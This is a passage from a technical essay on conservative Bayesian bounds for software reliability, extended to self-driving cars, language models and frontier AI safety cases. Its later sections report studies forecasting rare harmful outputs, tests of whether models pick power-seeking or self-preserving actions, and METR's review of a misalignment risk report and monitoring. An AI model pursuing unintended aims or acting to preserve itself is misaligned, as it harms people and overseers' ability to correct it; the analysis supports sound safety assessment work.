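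Their defence is convincing for a reactor protection system, where a failure would stop everything anyway, but less convincing for a large fleet, whose owners may need to know immediately whether to ground it. The owners could get a more useful answer by specifying more of their prior beliefs in advance. Salako and Muhammad show that the guarantee can stay above zero after a failure if the assessor gives probabilities for at least three intervals as well as for fault-freeness. In the worst prior, the lowest interval's weight sits at a failure probability of zero, where it cannot account for the failure. A middle interval, with limits on both sides, prevents all the remaining weight from sitting at 1.

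After a failure, the assessor's beliefs about faulty programs, which hardly seemed to matter while the record was clean, determine the guaranteed chance of surviving 10,000 demands. In one example, the assessor puts 90% on fault-freeness, 9% on a pfd up to 10^-6 and 0.9% on a pfd between 10^-6 and 10^-5. Further successes after the failure gradually raise the guaranteed chance, but never above 90.5%, which is the figure for a program with a pfd of exactly 10^-5. If the two boundaries are 10^-5 and 10^-3 instead, the ceiling is 0.0045%.

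The detail recorded about a failure also matters, because leaving it out can make an assessment meant to be conservative more optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a self-driving car's monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. An assessor is 95% confident in a bound on the monitor's failure probability, and then the monitor fails once. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of later successes restores the 95% confidence. If the log also records which kind of failure it was, and the assessor had not set a minimum probability for each kind, no number of successes is enough in the worst case.

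### Demands that are not independent

All these results assume that the demands are independent. But a program might go through long periods in which it would pass whether or not it was reliable. Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model in which one failure can make another more likely on the next demand, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The assessor states a probability that successive results are positively correlated in this way, and so can doubt independence without rejecting it.

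If there is even a small doubt of this kind about a program that cannot be fault-free, guaranteed confidence in a pfd bound rises at first as the clean run gets longer, then falls towards zero. This happens because a very long clean run is unlikely for any program with a pfd above zero if its results are independent, but quite likely for an unreliable program whose results are strongly correlated. Correlation could also reflect a problem with the tests, such as unrealistically easy demands or an oracle that misses failures.

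A belief in fault-freeness prevents the fall, as Salako and Zhao showed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), because a fault-free program also explains an endless clean run. But there is still a ceiling. If φ is the probability of positive correlation, the guaranteed confidence that the pfd is at most b can never exceed

Pp / [Pp + (1 − b)φ].

In the nuclear example, the assessor is 70% sure that a protection system is fault-free and wants to show that its pfd is at most 10^-4. With a φ of 5%, confidence in that bound cannot exceed 93.3%. Reaching 99% would require a φ below about 0.7%, which more tests of the same kind cannot achieve. The assessor would have to check the oracle, how the demands were generated, and whether the program resets between demands.

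### A new version or a new environment

Failure-free operation is also weaker evidence once the program or its environment changes. The standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find this too strict. Small changes can make a system much less reliable, but they rarely do, so past operation should still count as some evidence.

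If the assessor states only Pp, failure-free operation at the old plant adds nothing to the guarantee at a new plant where the same demands arise with different frequencies. In the worst case, the program has a fault that almost never caused a failure at the old plant but always will at the new one, so the guarantee falls back to Pp. If the program itself has changed, even Pp needs a fresh justification.

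Salako and colleagues therefore also ask the assessor for the probability that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Adding a separate safety monitor might justify a high value, because the new system should fail only on demands where the old one also failed. Fixing a bug justifies a somewhat lower one, since fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. They suggest basing the remaining doubt on how often similar changes have made things worse.

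*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of how much evidence from an earlier context can add. A self-driving car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer, when difficult conditions are less common. Before seeing any driving record, the assessor is 80% sure that the car's probability of failure per driving scenario is at most 10^-4 in each season, and 90% sure that this probability is no higher in summer than in winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer probability is at most 10^-3. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this minimum to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

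## Bounding the risk in case the safety claim is wrong

Few critical systems are simple enough for anyone to claim a high probability that they have no faults, so developers usually claim that the pfd is below some limit. Once a regulator accepts the claim, people tend to treat it as true, although some accepted claims turn out to be wrong. An assessor can allow for this by asking how dangerous the system could be if the claim were false.

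### The bound and two examples

Let qL be the claimed limit on the pfd and pL the assessor's confidence in the claim. If the claim is true, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most qL. If it is false, the chance could be much higher, but suppose the assessor is sure that it is no more than qH. By the rule of total probability,

P(fails) ≤ pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH.

Bishop and colleagues work through an example with a very strong claim. An assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 10^-9, and certain that it is no worse than 10^-3. The bound is then

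0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5,

or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. If the developers had somehow proved 10^-12 with the same confidence, the bound would still be 10^-5.

Strigini applied the same arithmetic to an invented population of airliners in a June 2025 talk. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have an accident probability of at most 10^-7 per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 10^-2. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is accepts a risk of up to

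0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3.

This is again an average over a population, and no model in it has a risk near 10^-3.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same reasoning to global catastrophes. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Bishop and colleagues use an upper limit for the risk if the argument fails, but this paper uses a best guess, so its result is an estimate.

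They also suggest looking for flaws in the background theory, the model of the particular problem, and the calculations. Based on data on hospital dosing errors, they think one in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. If errors are independent, an analysis with 100 such calculations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Independent checks should catch many of these mistakes, and a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, but 99% confidence in a long safety analysis is still a strong claim.

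### Why 95% confidence in 10^-3 is not enough

Suppose an assessor says only "I am 95% confident that the pfd is at most 10^-3". They have given no upper limit for the case where the claim is wrong, so qH has to be 1. The bound on the average pfd is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051,

or about one failure in 20 demands. The bound can never be lower than the doubt itself, however small the claimed pfd.

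This is a problem for an informal argument that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues examined in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). They report that at one stage of the discussions about the Sizewell B reactor, people seemed to reason roughly that because they were fairly confident the pfd was below 10^-4, they could claim only 10^-3 and treat that figure as certain.

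By the formula above, this works only if the assessor is at least 99.91% confident in the 10^-4 claim. At Sizewell B, nobody had stated how confident the assessors were, how confident the regulator needed them to be, or what to do about the remaining doubt. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright had already argued in *Confidence* (2007) for putting a number on confidence in such claims. A British advisory group had also discussed a rule that developers should be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", to match the existing rule for risk, but by 2011 nobody had adopted it.

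### What accident-free operation adds

A system that always fails would do so on the first demand, so even a short record without failures rules out the worst possibilities. Bishop and colleagues showed in 2011 how far the bound then falls. They used the worst-case method described earlier for fault-freeness, but started from confidence in a pfd limit. In the worst case, all the confidence sits exactly at qL and all the doubt at a single higher value, z. After n demands without a failure, the average pfd is at most

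[pL × qL(1 − qL)^n + (1 − pL) × z(1 − z)^n] / [pL(1 − qL)^n + (1 − pL)(1 − z)^n],

where z is whichever value makes the result largest. Before any operation z is 1, and it moves down towards qL as the record grows.

In 2024, Bishop and colleagues reported that an assessor who is 80% confident that the pfd is at most 10^-5 needs about 1,000 accident-free demands to believe a bound of 10^-4. With n = 1,000, the formula gives a bound of 9.4 × 10^-5. The worst z is about 1.09 × 10^-3, and a system with that pfd would survive 1,000 demands with probability 0.336. The numerator is therefore 0.8 × 10^-5 × 0.990 + 0.2 × 1.09 × 10^-3 × 0.336, or about 8.1 × 10^-5, and the denominator is 0.8 × 0.990 + 0.2 × 0.336, or about 0.86.

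The first few failure-free demands lower the bound the most. In an example from the 2011 paper, an assessor is 99% confident in a pfd of 5 × 10^-4. The bound starts at about 0.0105 and drops to 5.7 × 10^-4 after 50 such demands. The reasoning at Sizewell B would also have needed little testing to support it. Someone who was only 95% confident in 10^-4 could safely use 10^-3 as the average pfd after 21 representative demands without a failure.

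Keeping qH fixed during this update would be a mistake. In Strigini's population, if every bad model had a risk of exactly 10^-2 per flight, a model that completed 1,000 flights without an accident would almost certainly not be bad, and the average risk would fall to 1.5 × 10^-7. But if 10^-2 is only the worst risk that a bad model could have, a model with a risk near 10^-3 might well have completed those flights without an accident. The bound on the average risk is then 3.9 × 10^-5, more than 250 times higher.

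The bound never falls below qL, however long the record, because the assessor has not said how far below qL the pfd might be. A belief that the system may have no faults removes this limit. Suppose the 80% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 10^-5 includes a 50% probability that the system has no faults. After 100,000 demands without failure, the bound is 2.7 × 10^-6, compared with 1.1 × 10^-5 without that belief, and it continues to fall with further failure-free demands.

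### A stronger claim or a backup claim

Developers who find the early bound too high might try to prove a smaller qL or look for evidence that the system would still be fairly safe if their main claim were wrong. The table compares the two approaches, starting from 80% confidence in the main claim. The backup claim is that the pfd is certainly no worse than 10^-3.

| Accident-free demands | Main claim 10^-5 | Main claim 10^-7 | Main claim 10^-5 with backup |
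|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.1 × 10^-4 |
| 100 | 8.5 × 10^-4 | 8.4 × 10^-4 | 1.9 × 10^-4 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 × 10^-5 | 8.5 × 10^-5 | 9.4 × 10^-5 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10^-5 | 8.6 × 10^-6 | 1.8 × 10^-5 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 9.5 × 10^-7 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |

A main claim that is a hundred times stronger makes almost no difference for the first 1,000 demands, because the risk during that time comes from the 20% chance that the claim is false. The backup claim cuts the initial bound by a factor of nearly 1,000. It stops helping after about 1,000 demands, because by then the record already makes a pfd much above 10^-3 hard to believe.

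Strigini uses this to explain why regulators like to see a weaker fallback claim in a safety analysis. Analyses often include an argument that, even if the main claim of 10^-7 were wrong, certain facts would still support 10^-4. This would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but he thinks regulators are right to want it. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025), which followed the talk, argues that evidence for even a modest level of safety can improve the bound in early operation.

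A backup claim can be wrong too, so developers may need several. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in 10^-7 and, if that is wrong, 95% confident in 10^-4. With nothing further to rely on, the bound is

0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × (0.95 × 10^-4 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 5 × 10^-3.

If the assessor can also be sure that the pfd is no worse than 10^-2, the final 1 becomes 10^-2 and the bound falls to 6 × 10^-5. The weakest claim in the chain therefore reduces the initial risk the most.

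The 95% in this example has to be the confidence in the backup claim once the main claim has failed. If both claims rest on the same assumption, both could fail if it is wrong. For instance, Boeing's simulator sessions for the 737 MAX left out the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS, so they could not have supported a backup claim about how pilots would cope with that failure.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a similar choice for developers of advanced AI.

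The 2025 paper contrasts a strong claim, such as that a deployed system poses no cyber-risk, with a weaker claim that limits the probability of serious harm and that people can hold with more confidence. It leaves open how to combine a claim's strength with the confidence in it, but the bound gives one way. If qH is 1, 90% confidence in 10^-9 gives a bound of 0.1, while 99.9% confidence in 10^-4 gives 1.1 × 10^-3, so the weaker claim is much more useful before there is any operating record.

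### Staged deployment

Operators often start with a few copies of a new system and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this into a procedure, with self-driving vehicles as their example:

1. Choose the probability of no accident that the next period of operation must have, such as 95%.
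2. Estimate Pp, the probability that the self-driving functions have no dangerous fault.
3. Use the worst-case prediction to find k, the amount of future operation that each unit of accident-free operation can justify.
4. Run a small fleet, and allow no more than k times the operation completed so far. This allowance is called the confidence horizon.
5. Convert the horizon into months for the planned fleet, and expand more slowly if it is too short.

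For a 95% chance of no accident, k is 5 when Pp is 0.92, 1 when Pp is 0.82, and only 0.2 when Pp is 0.5. If k is 5 and the fleet stays the same size, one year without an accident justifies another five years of operation.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed. With k = 5, one year of production justifies about another year and a half.

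In one example, five vehicles run for two years on a restricted site such as a mine, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. With a k of 5, this supports another 600 vehicle-months. The five vehicles would take ten years to use those up, but if a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the growing fleet would use them up in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months, which gives managers more time to react to new information.

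For cars on public roads, a high probability of no faults is implausible. Bishop and colleagues instead suppose 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most 10^-8 per kilometre, and require a 90% chance of no accident. This gives a k of 3, so accident-free driving justifies three times as much further driving. One test car in the first month can become three in the second and nine in the third. By the end of the third month, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, which justifies another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. The calculation treats an accident rate of 10^-8 as zero. This is reasonable for the first 100 vehicle-months, at 10,000 km per car each month, because a fleet with exactly that rate would have only about a 1% chance of an accident over that distance.

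The procedure cannot justify the first month, since k times no experience is zero. At that point the developers have only their 80% confidence, so they need some other protection, such as a human driver ready to take over. Although each later stage carries a 10% risk, the chance of any accident over all the stages together is at most about 20%, as long as the approximation holds.

In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby thinks this is roughly how certification of aircraft software already works, an idea he credits to Strigini and Povyakalo. A new type enters service in small numbers, so flight tests only need to support confidence in roughly the first six months. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when more aircraft are flying. Suppose an aircraft type has a Pp of 0.92 and completes 2,000 hours of representative test flights. With a k of 5, the tests cover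 10,000 hours of operation, enough for six aircraft to fly for six months at 3,000 hours a year each. If they have no accident, the total of 11,000 hours would cover 36 aircraft for the next six months.

This works only while the vehicles and their use stay the same, or change in ways that can be shown to be no worse. It also assumes no accidents. A single accident removes all the confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, because if the target is one serious accident in 10^8 km, an accident in the first 10^5 km is a strong warning. But a vehicle that exactly meets that target has about a 50% chance of an accident by 0.7 × 10^8 km, so a large fleet eventually needs a method that allows for failures. Salako and Muhammad provide one for monitors that can fail in two ways. If the log doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, they calculate the confidence for every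 possibility and use the lowest.

### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

If an assessor has 90% confidence in a pfd of 10^-6 and no backup claim, the bound on the probability that a new aircraft crashes on its first flight is about 0.1. It is hard to believe that one in ten carefully certified types would do so. Bishop and colleagues concluded in 2011 that bounds based only on prior beliefs were too conservative to be useful in practice.

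One reply is that a bound only limits the risk and does not estimate it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, say that the risk in this example lies between about zero and about 0.1, not between zero and 10^-6. This is correct, but such a wide range does little to help a regulator decide whether the aircraft should fly. Ord and colleagues answer a related objection, that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the risk as raise it. They point out that when the claimed probability is tiny, almost any other value is higher. This implies that the correction should be upward, but it doesn't establish how large the correction should be.

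Pessimism can also lead to a more dangerous choice. Suppose a plant has an old shutdown system with a known pfd of 10^-3 and could replace it with a new one that is 95% likely to have a pfd of at most 10^-4. With a qH of 1, the bound on the new system's pfd is about 0.05, so a cautious manager would keep the old system. But if the new system's pfd would realistically be about 10^-2 when the claim is wrong, its average pfd is at most 6 × 10^-4, and replacing the old system would reduce the risk.

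The objection therefore seems right when qH is set to 1 only because nobody has looked for a better value. Evidence about how bad wrong claims tend to be can greatly change the result. The 737 MAX crashed roughly once per million flight hours. If no bad airliner model had a risk above 10^-5 per flight, Strigini's 10% would add only 10^-6 to the average risk, instead of 10^-3. The 737 MAX alone cannot establish such a limit, and the first Ariane 5, whose guidance system was certain to fail, shows that the risk can be far higher when a claim is wrong.

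The objection also loses force once a system is in use. While n is much smaller than 1/qL, the bound is approximately

qL + 0.37 × (1 − pL) / (pL × n).

An assessor with 99% confidence in 10^-9 could therefore believe that the average pfd is 2 × 10^-9 after about 3.7 million accident-free demands, even if qH was 1 at the start. Testing alone would need more than two billion demands under the zero-failure rule to show a pfd of 2 × 10^-9 with 99% confidence. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first is an average and the second is a bound held with 99% confidence. The first also depends on the assessor having good grounds for the initial 99% confidence before operation begins.

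## Judging whether the method carries over to machine-learned systems

The calculations so far start from a belief that someone can defend by pointing to a specification, a proof or a review of the code. There is much less evidence of this kind for a machine-learned model. Its developers choose an architecture and training data, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs score well. The rules of probability still apply, but the numbers that go into them are much harder to justify.

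### Which conditions a large model meets

A language model that answers questions from the public meets some of the conditions surprisingly well if each conversation counts as one demand. Its parameters stay fixed between releases, and a new conversation normally starts with an empty history, so the model resets much as the reactor shutdown device does. Features that carry memories or files from one conversation to the next prevent this reset.

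Collecting enough demands isn't a problem either. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). By the zero-failure rule, three billion queries without a failure would support a pfd of 10^-9 with 95% confidence. That is a day or two of traffic, whereas a single flight control system would need more than 300,000 years to run for three billion hours. But heavy use makes the target stricter. At two billion queries a day, a pfd of 10^-9 means an average of two failures a day, and keeping the expected number below one a year would require a pfd of about 10^-12. Someone would also have to recognise a failure among billions of answers, and the evidence arrives only after release.

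A language model usually chooses each word, or part of a word, at random from a probability distribution. The same question can therefore get a safe answer on one occasion and a dangerous one on the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query x produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. If we write this as e(x), the pfd becomes

pfd = the sum of p(x) × e(x) over all queries x.

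For a conventional program, e(x) is either zero or one. A language model is fault-free only if e(x) is zero for every query it could receive. Standard models assign a nonzero probability to every possible next word, so every forbidden text has some chance of being produced unless the sampling procedure discards unlikely words.

Even without this technicality, a high probability of fault-freeness would be hard to believe. Bishop and colleagues think it is generally implausible for the control functions of self-driving vehicles, which have a much narrower task than a chatbot. The guarantee that a system's chance of surviving any number of demands is at least Pp is then almost useless. An assessor could still claim quasi-fault-freeness, but would need evidence that the pfd is tiny.

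The lack of a complete specification also makes it harder to decide what counts as a failure. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, list four assumptions of traditional safety engineering: a human can take over, behaviour is predictable enough to test, the operating context is well defined, and the specification is correct and complete before operation begins. They argue that AI systems break all four. An automatic emergency brake, for example, has to act faster than any driver could, so no human can take over in time. An assessor can partly get around the lack of a complete specification, because fault-freeness concerns only safety failures. This works for a requirement such as "the car does not hit a pedestrian", whose violations are clear enough to count. "The model does not give harmful advice" is much vaguer, and two assessors reading the same conversations could report different failure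 rates.

The operational profile also changes after release, as people find new uses for the model and some attack it. An attacker can pick the worst query and repeat it. If that query works one time in 100, it has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts. The average failure rate over ordinary users is a poor measure of this risk.

Finally, developers replace models often. Bishop and colleagues think that, for self-driving cars sold to the public, the pfd could be assumed constant only for short periods between upgrades. They add that repairs to a learned system might make its pfd go up and down without clear improvement. An engineer who edits one routine in a conventional program can often show which other routines the change cannot affect, but retraining can change any output. This makes it harder to justify a high probability that the new version is no worse than the old.

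### Rest the claim on a simpler part

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose trusting the learned parts of a system as little as possible. They argue that assuring a critical component requires a near-complete understanding of its behavior, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Developers can't show that they have avoided faults, and they usually have no specification to verify against. The prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs is also hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want simpler components, some of them built and assured conventionally, to guard the learned ones. They contrast this with a "trustworthy" perspective, which tries to assure the learned component itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has moved from "safe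 use of AI" to "safe AI", when they think it should move the other way.

This approach fits the method well, because the two-channel bound never required the complex channel to be fault-free. Suppose the learned driving software of a truck in a mine creates a dangerous situation on no more than one trip in 10,000, which testing could establish. A simple monitor watches for obstacles and brakes if the truck approaches one too quickly. If there is a 5% chance that the monitor has a fault, and beliefs about the two are independent, the probability of an accident is at most

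10^-4 × 0.05 = 5 × 10^-6 per trip.

Bishop and colleagues find it plausible that monitors like this in a mine or factory have a high probability of being fault-free. They don't claim the same for cars on public roads. Dangerous situations in traffic can be too complex for a simple rule to detect, and a car that braked whenever it was in doubt would take too long to get anywhere.

A developer can also claim near-zero failure for one narrow property. In Rueß and Burton's example, a car that starts emergency braking within a defined set of safe states stays within that set. Engineers might prove this from the car's dynamics, but the proof assumes that the car has located the obstacles. If a learned perception system misses one obstacle in 10,000, even a perfect braking routine can't compensate for those misses.

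Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this problem is common, because many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. They suggest using diverse methods of perception and restricting each to narrow conditions in which it is easier to assess. But such a guard is no longer plausibly fault-free, so the bound above does not apply. If fog makes both the main system and its guard fail, multiplying their failure rates would repeat the mistake of assuming that failures are independent, which Knight and Leveson exposed in independently written programs.

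The same difficulty arises with language models for most of the harms people worry about. Ordinary code can stop a customer-service model from issuing a refund above $100, and an assessor could put a high probability on that code being fault-free, whatever the model writes. But no equally simple check can detect dangerous medical advice.

### Counting miles driven

Where no simple part can carry the claim, an assessor can try to measure the failure rate of the whole system. Self-driving cars have the most developed example. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate of fatal accidents at a little over 10 per billion miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated, in *Driving to Safety*, how far a driverless fleet would have to go to match human drivers. With a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence gives

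3.0 / (1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. This looked hopeless for testing before sale, and it was a good argument at the time against waiting for statistical proof.

Fleets have since grown enough for their mileage to provide some evidence about fatality rates. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reported 127 million miles without a driver up to September 2025. If there had been no deaths, that distance would have given 75% confidence that the fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

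In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. A fair comparison should count this death, even though it seems odd to call it a failure of the Waymo, because the human rate also includes deaths that were somebody else's fault. Counting it raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Less severe crashes happen more often than fatal ones, so an assessor can estimate their rate sooner. Waymo has reported around 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer in those places. To estimate the rate of fatal crashes from this figure, an assessor has to assume that the cars avoid fatal crashes about as well as other serious ones. That is plausible, but a rare fault that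 shows up only at high speed would make it false.

The 127 million miles also come from many versions of the software, and the current version has driven only a fraction of them. Unless the developer can show that each change left safety no worse, the total measures the company's record over several years rather than the safety of the current version.

Direct counting works here partly because the target is less strict than in aviation. At 30 miles per hour, the human fatality rate is about 3 × 10^-7 per hour, about 300 times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition.

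### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

A developer assessing a language model before release can't wait for billions of queries. A test of 1,000 queries without a failure supports only the claim that the pfd is at most 3 × 10^-3, at 95% confidence. Jones and colleagues get more information from such a test by recording how close each query came to causing a failure.

Their method looks at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. If we rank the queries and note the probability reached by the top one in 100, the top one in 1,000 and so on, these values tend to rise in a regular way:

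1. Write each elicitation probability as p and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of n, where a "one in n" query is one that only a fraction 1/n of queries equal or exceed.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

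Suppose the top one in 100 queries has a probability of 10^-6 of producing an unsafe answer, and the top one in 1,000 has a probability of 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the method applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase. The top one in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the top one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict unsafe answers even if every test query produced a safe one. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and holds only if the tail of the distribution has a suitable shape.

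To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They calculated the probability that versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, would give one specific harmful answer. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with what happened in much larger sets. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

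| Forecast | Average error | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen danger level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the second forecast, they used the probability of a revealing keyword instead of the full answer.

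An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been wrong by a very large factor. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. That is still a lot, since underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates.

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If every query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 500,000 queries have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one.

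In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled full answers from a model 100 or 500 times per query and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. They also tested whether instructions from a business customer, such as "act as a health assistant", would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error for the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. However, a model's choice between two listed options may not match what it does when it acts freely.

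These results make the method useful for finding problems early, but an assessor shouldn't treat a forecast as an upper bound on the pfd. The experiments extended at most three powers of ten beyond the test set, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they haven't checked. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so the accuracy figures don't cover users who change their habits or attackers who adapt to the model.

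### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier AI, have started to write safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case for the claim that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. That case includes the three-stage argument, described earlier, that the developer would take the model offline within a week of a new kind of attack.

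The argument has seven components: evidence for each of the three stages, and four side-claims about whether the evidence and reasoning are adequate. The paper's illustrative figures give low confidence in the whole argument. To reach 95% overall, each component would need about 99.3%, or about 99.93% in a case with 70 components. The newer rules for combining confidence don't help much here, because all three stages have to work.

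It is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in detecting an unknown kind of attack. Assessors using Assurance 2.0 are supposed to estimate the risk from any remaining doubt, but they can't say how likely or harmful an attack is if nobody knows what it would look like. The paper suggests that systems might instead need to be resilient enough to cope with surprises.

To make the inputs less subjective, the paper proposes a version of the Delphi method in which language models act as the experts, giving estimates and revising them after seeing each other's reasons. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is an improvement on an unexplained guess. But models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a figure is well calibrated.

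Even a justified 95% confidence would not tell an assessor how often harm occurs. If the doubt is about whether the monitoring works at all, the 5% is the chance that it doesn't, in which case the developer might miss every new attack, rather than one in 20. To estimate harm, an assessor would also need to know how often such attacks occur and how much damage they do in a week. According to the paper, a numerical target may have to become part of the claim itself.

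How far anyone can support such a number depends on whether the system exists and can be tested. An appendix to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* distinguishes four situations:

| Situation | Main evidence | What evaluators can check |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists and its behaviour can be tested directly | Measurements, tests and operating experience | The answer itself, within a stated tolerance |
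| The system exists but nobody can test it exhaustively | Tests within a limited range, similar systems and earlier operation | Part of the answer, with explicit remaining doubt |
| The system doesn't exist yet but is of a known kind | Predecessors, components and established theory | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent and theory |
| The system is unprecedented | Analogies, historical base rates and contested theory | The quality of the reasoning and of the review process |

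A simple shutdown device belongs in the first situation and a deployed language model in the second. A company deciding whether to train a larger model of the same design is in the third, as licensing authorities often are when they make decisions about plants that nobody has built. Artificial superintelligence belongs in the fourth, according to the appendix. An assessor there has no operating record and no obvious reference class, so a probability of catastrophe would be a degree of belief with very little evidence to calibrate it. The advice is to make decisions that move the system into the second situation, for instance by deploying it gradually. This helps only if a mistake in the early stages would be survivable.

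### A misalignment risk described as "low"

A developer might also state a risk in words instead of numbers, for example by reporting that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less weight to safeguards or to training meant to align the models. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

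The main safety claim here would be that the models are not dangerously misaligned, and the backup claim would be that a misaligned model couldn't cause a catastrophe. METR relied mostly on the backup claim. This is legitimate, and a good backup claim can reduce the early risk more than a stronger main claim can. In an invented example, a 50% chance of misalignment and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe during some period would give a risk of 5 × 10^-4 for that period.

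The word "low" does not imply any such frequency, since one reader might take it as 1% a year and another as one in a million. METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much its agreement can raise confidence in the rating. Suppose a review like this would accept a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. Someone who was 80% sure that the risk was low should then be only about 84% sure after the review accepted the rating.

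A backup claim based on limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve. If a later model had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe when misaligned, the risk in the example would rise a hundredfold, to 5%, even if the evidence about its alignment were just as good.
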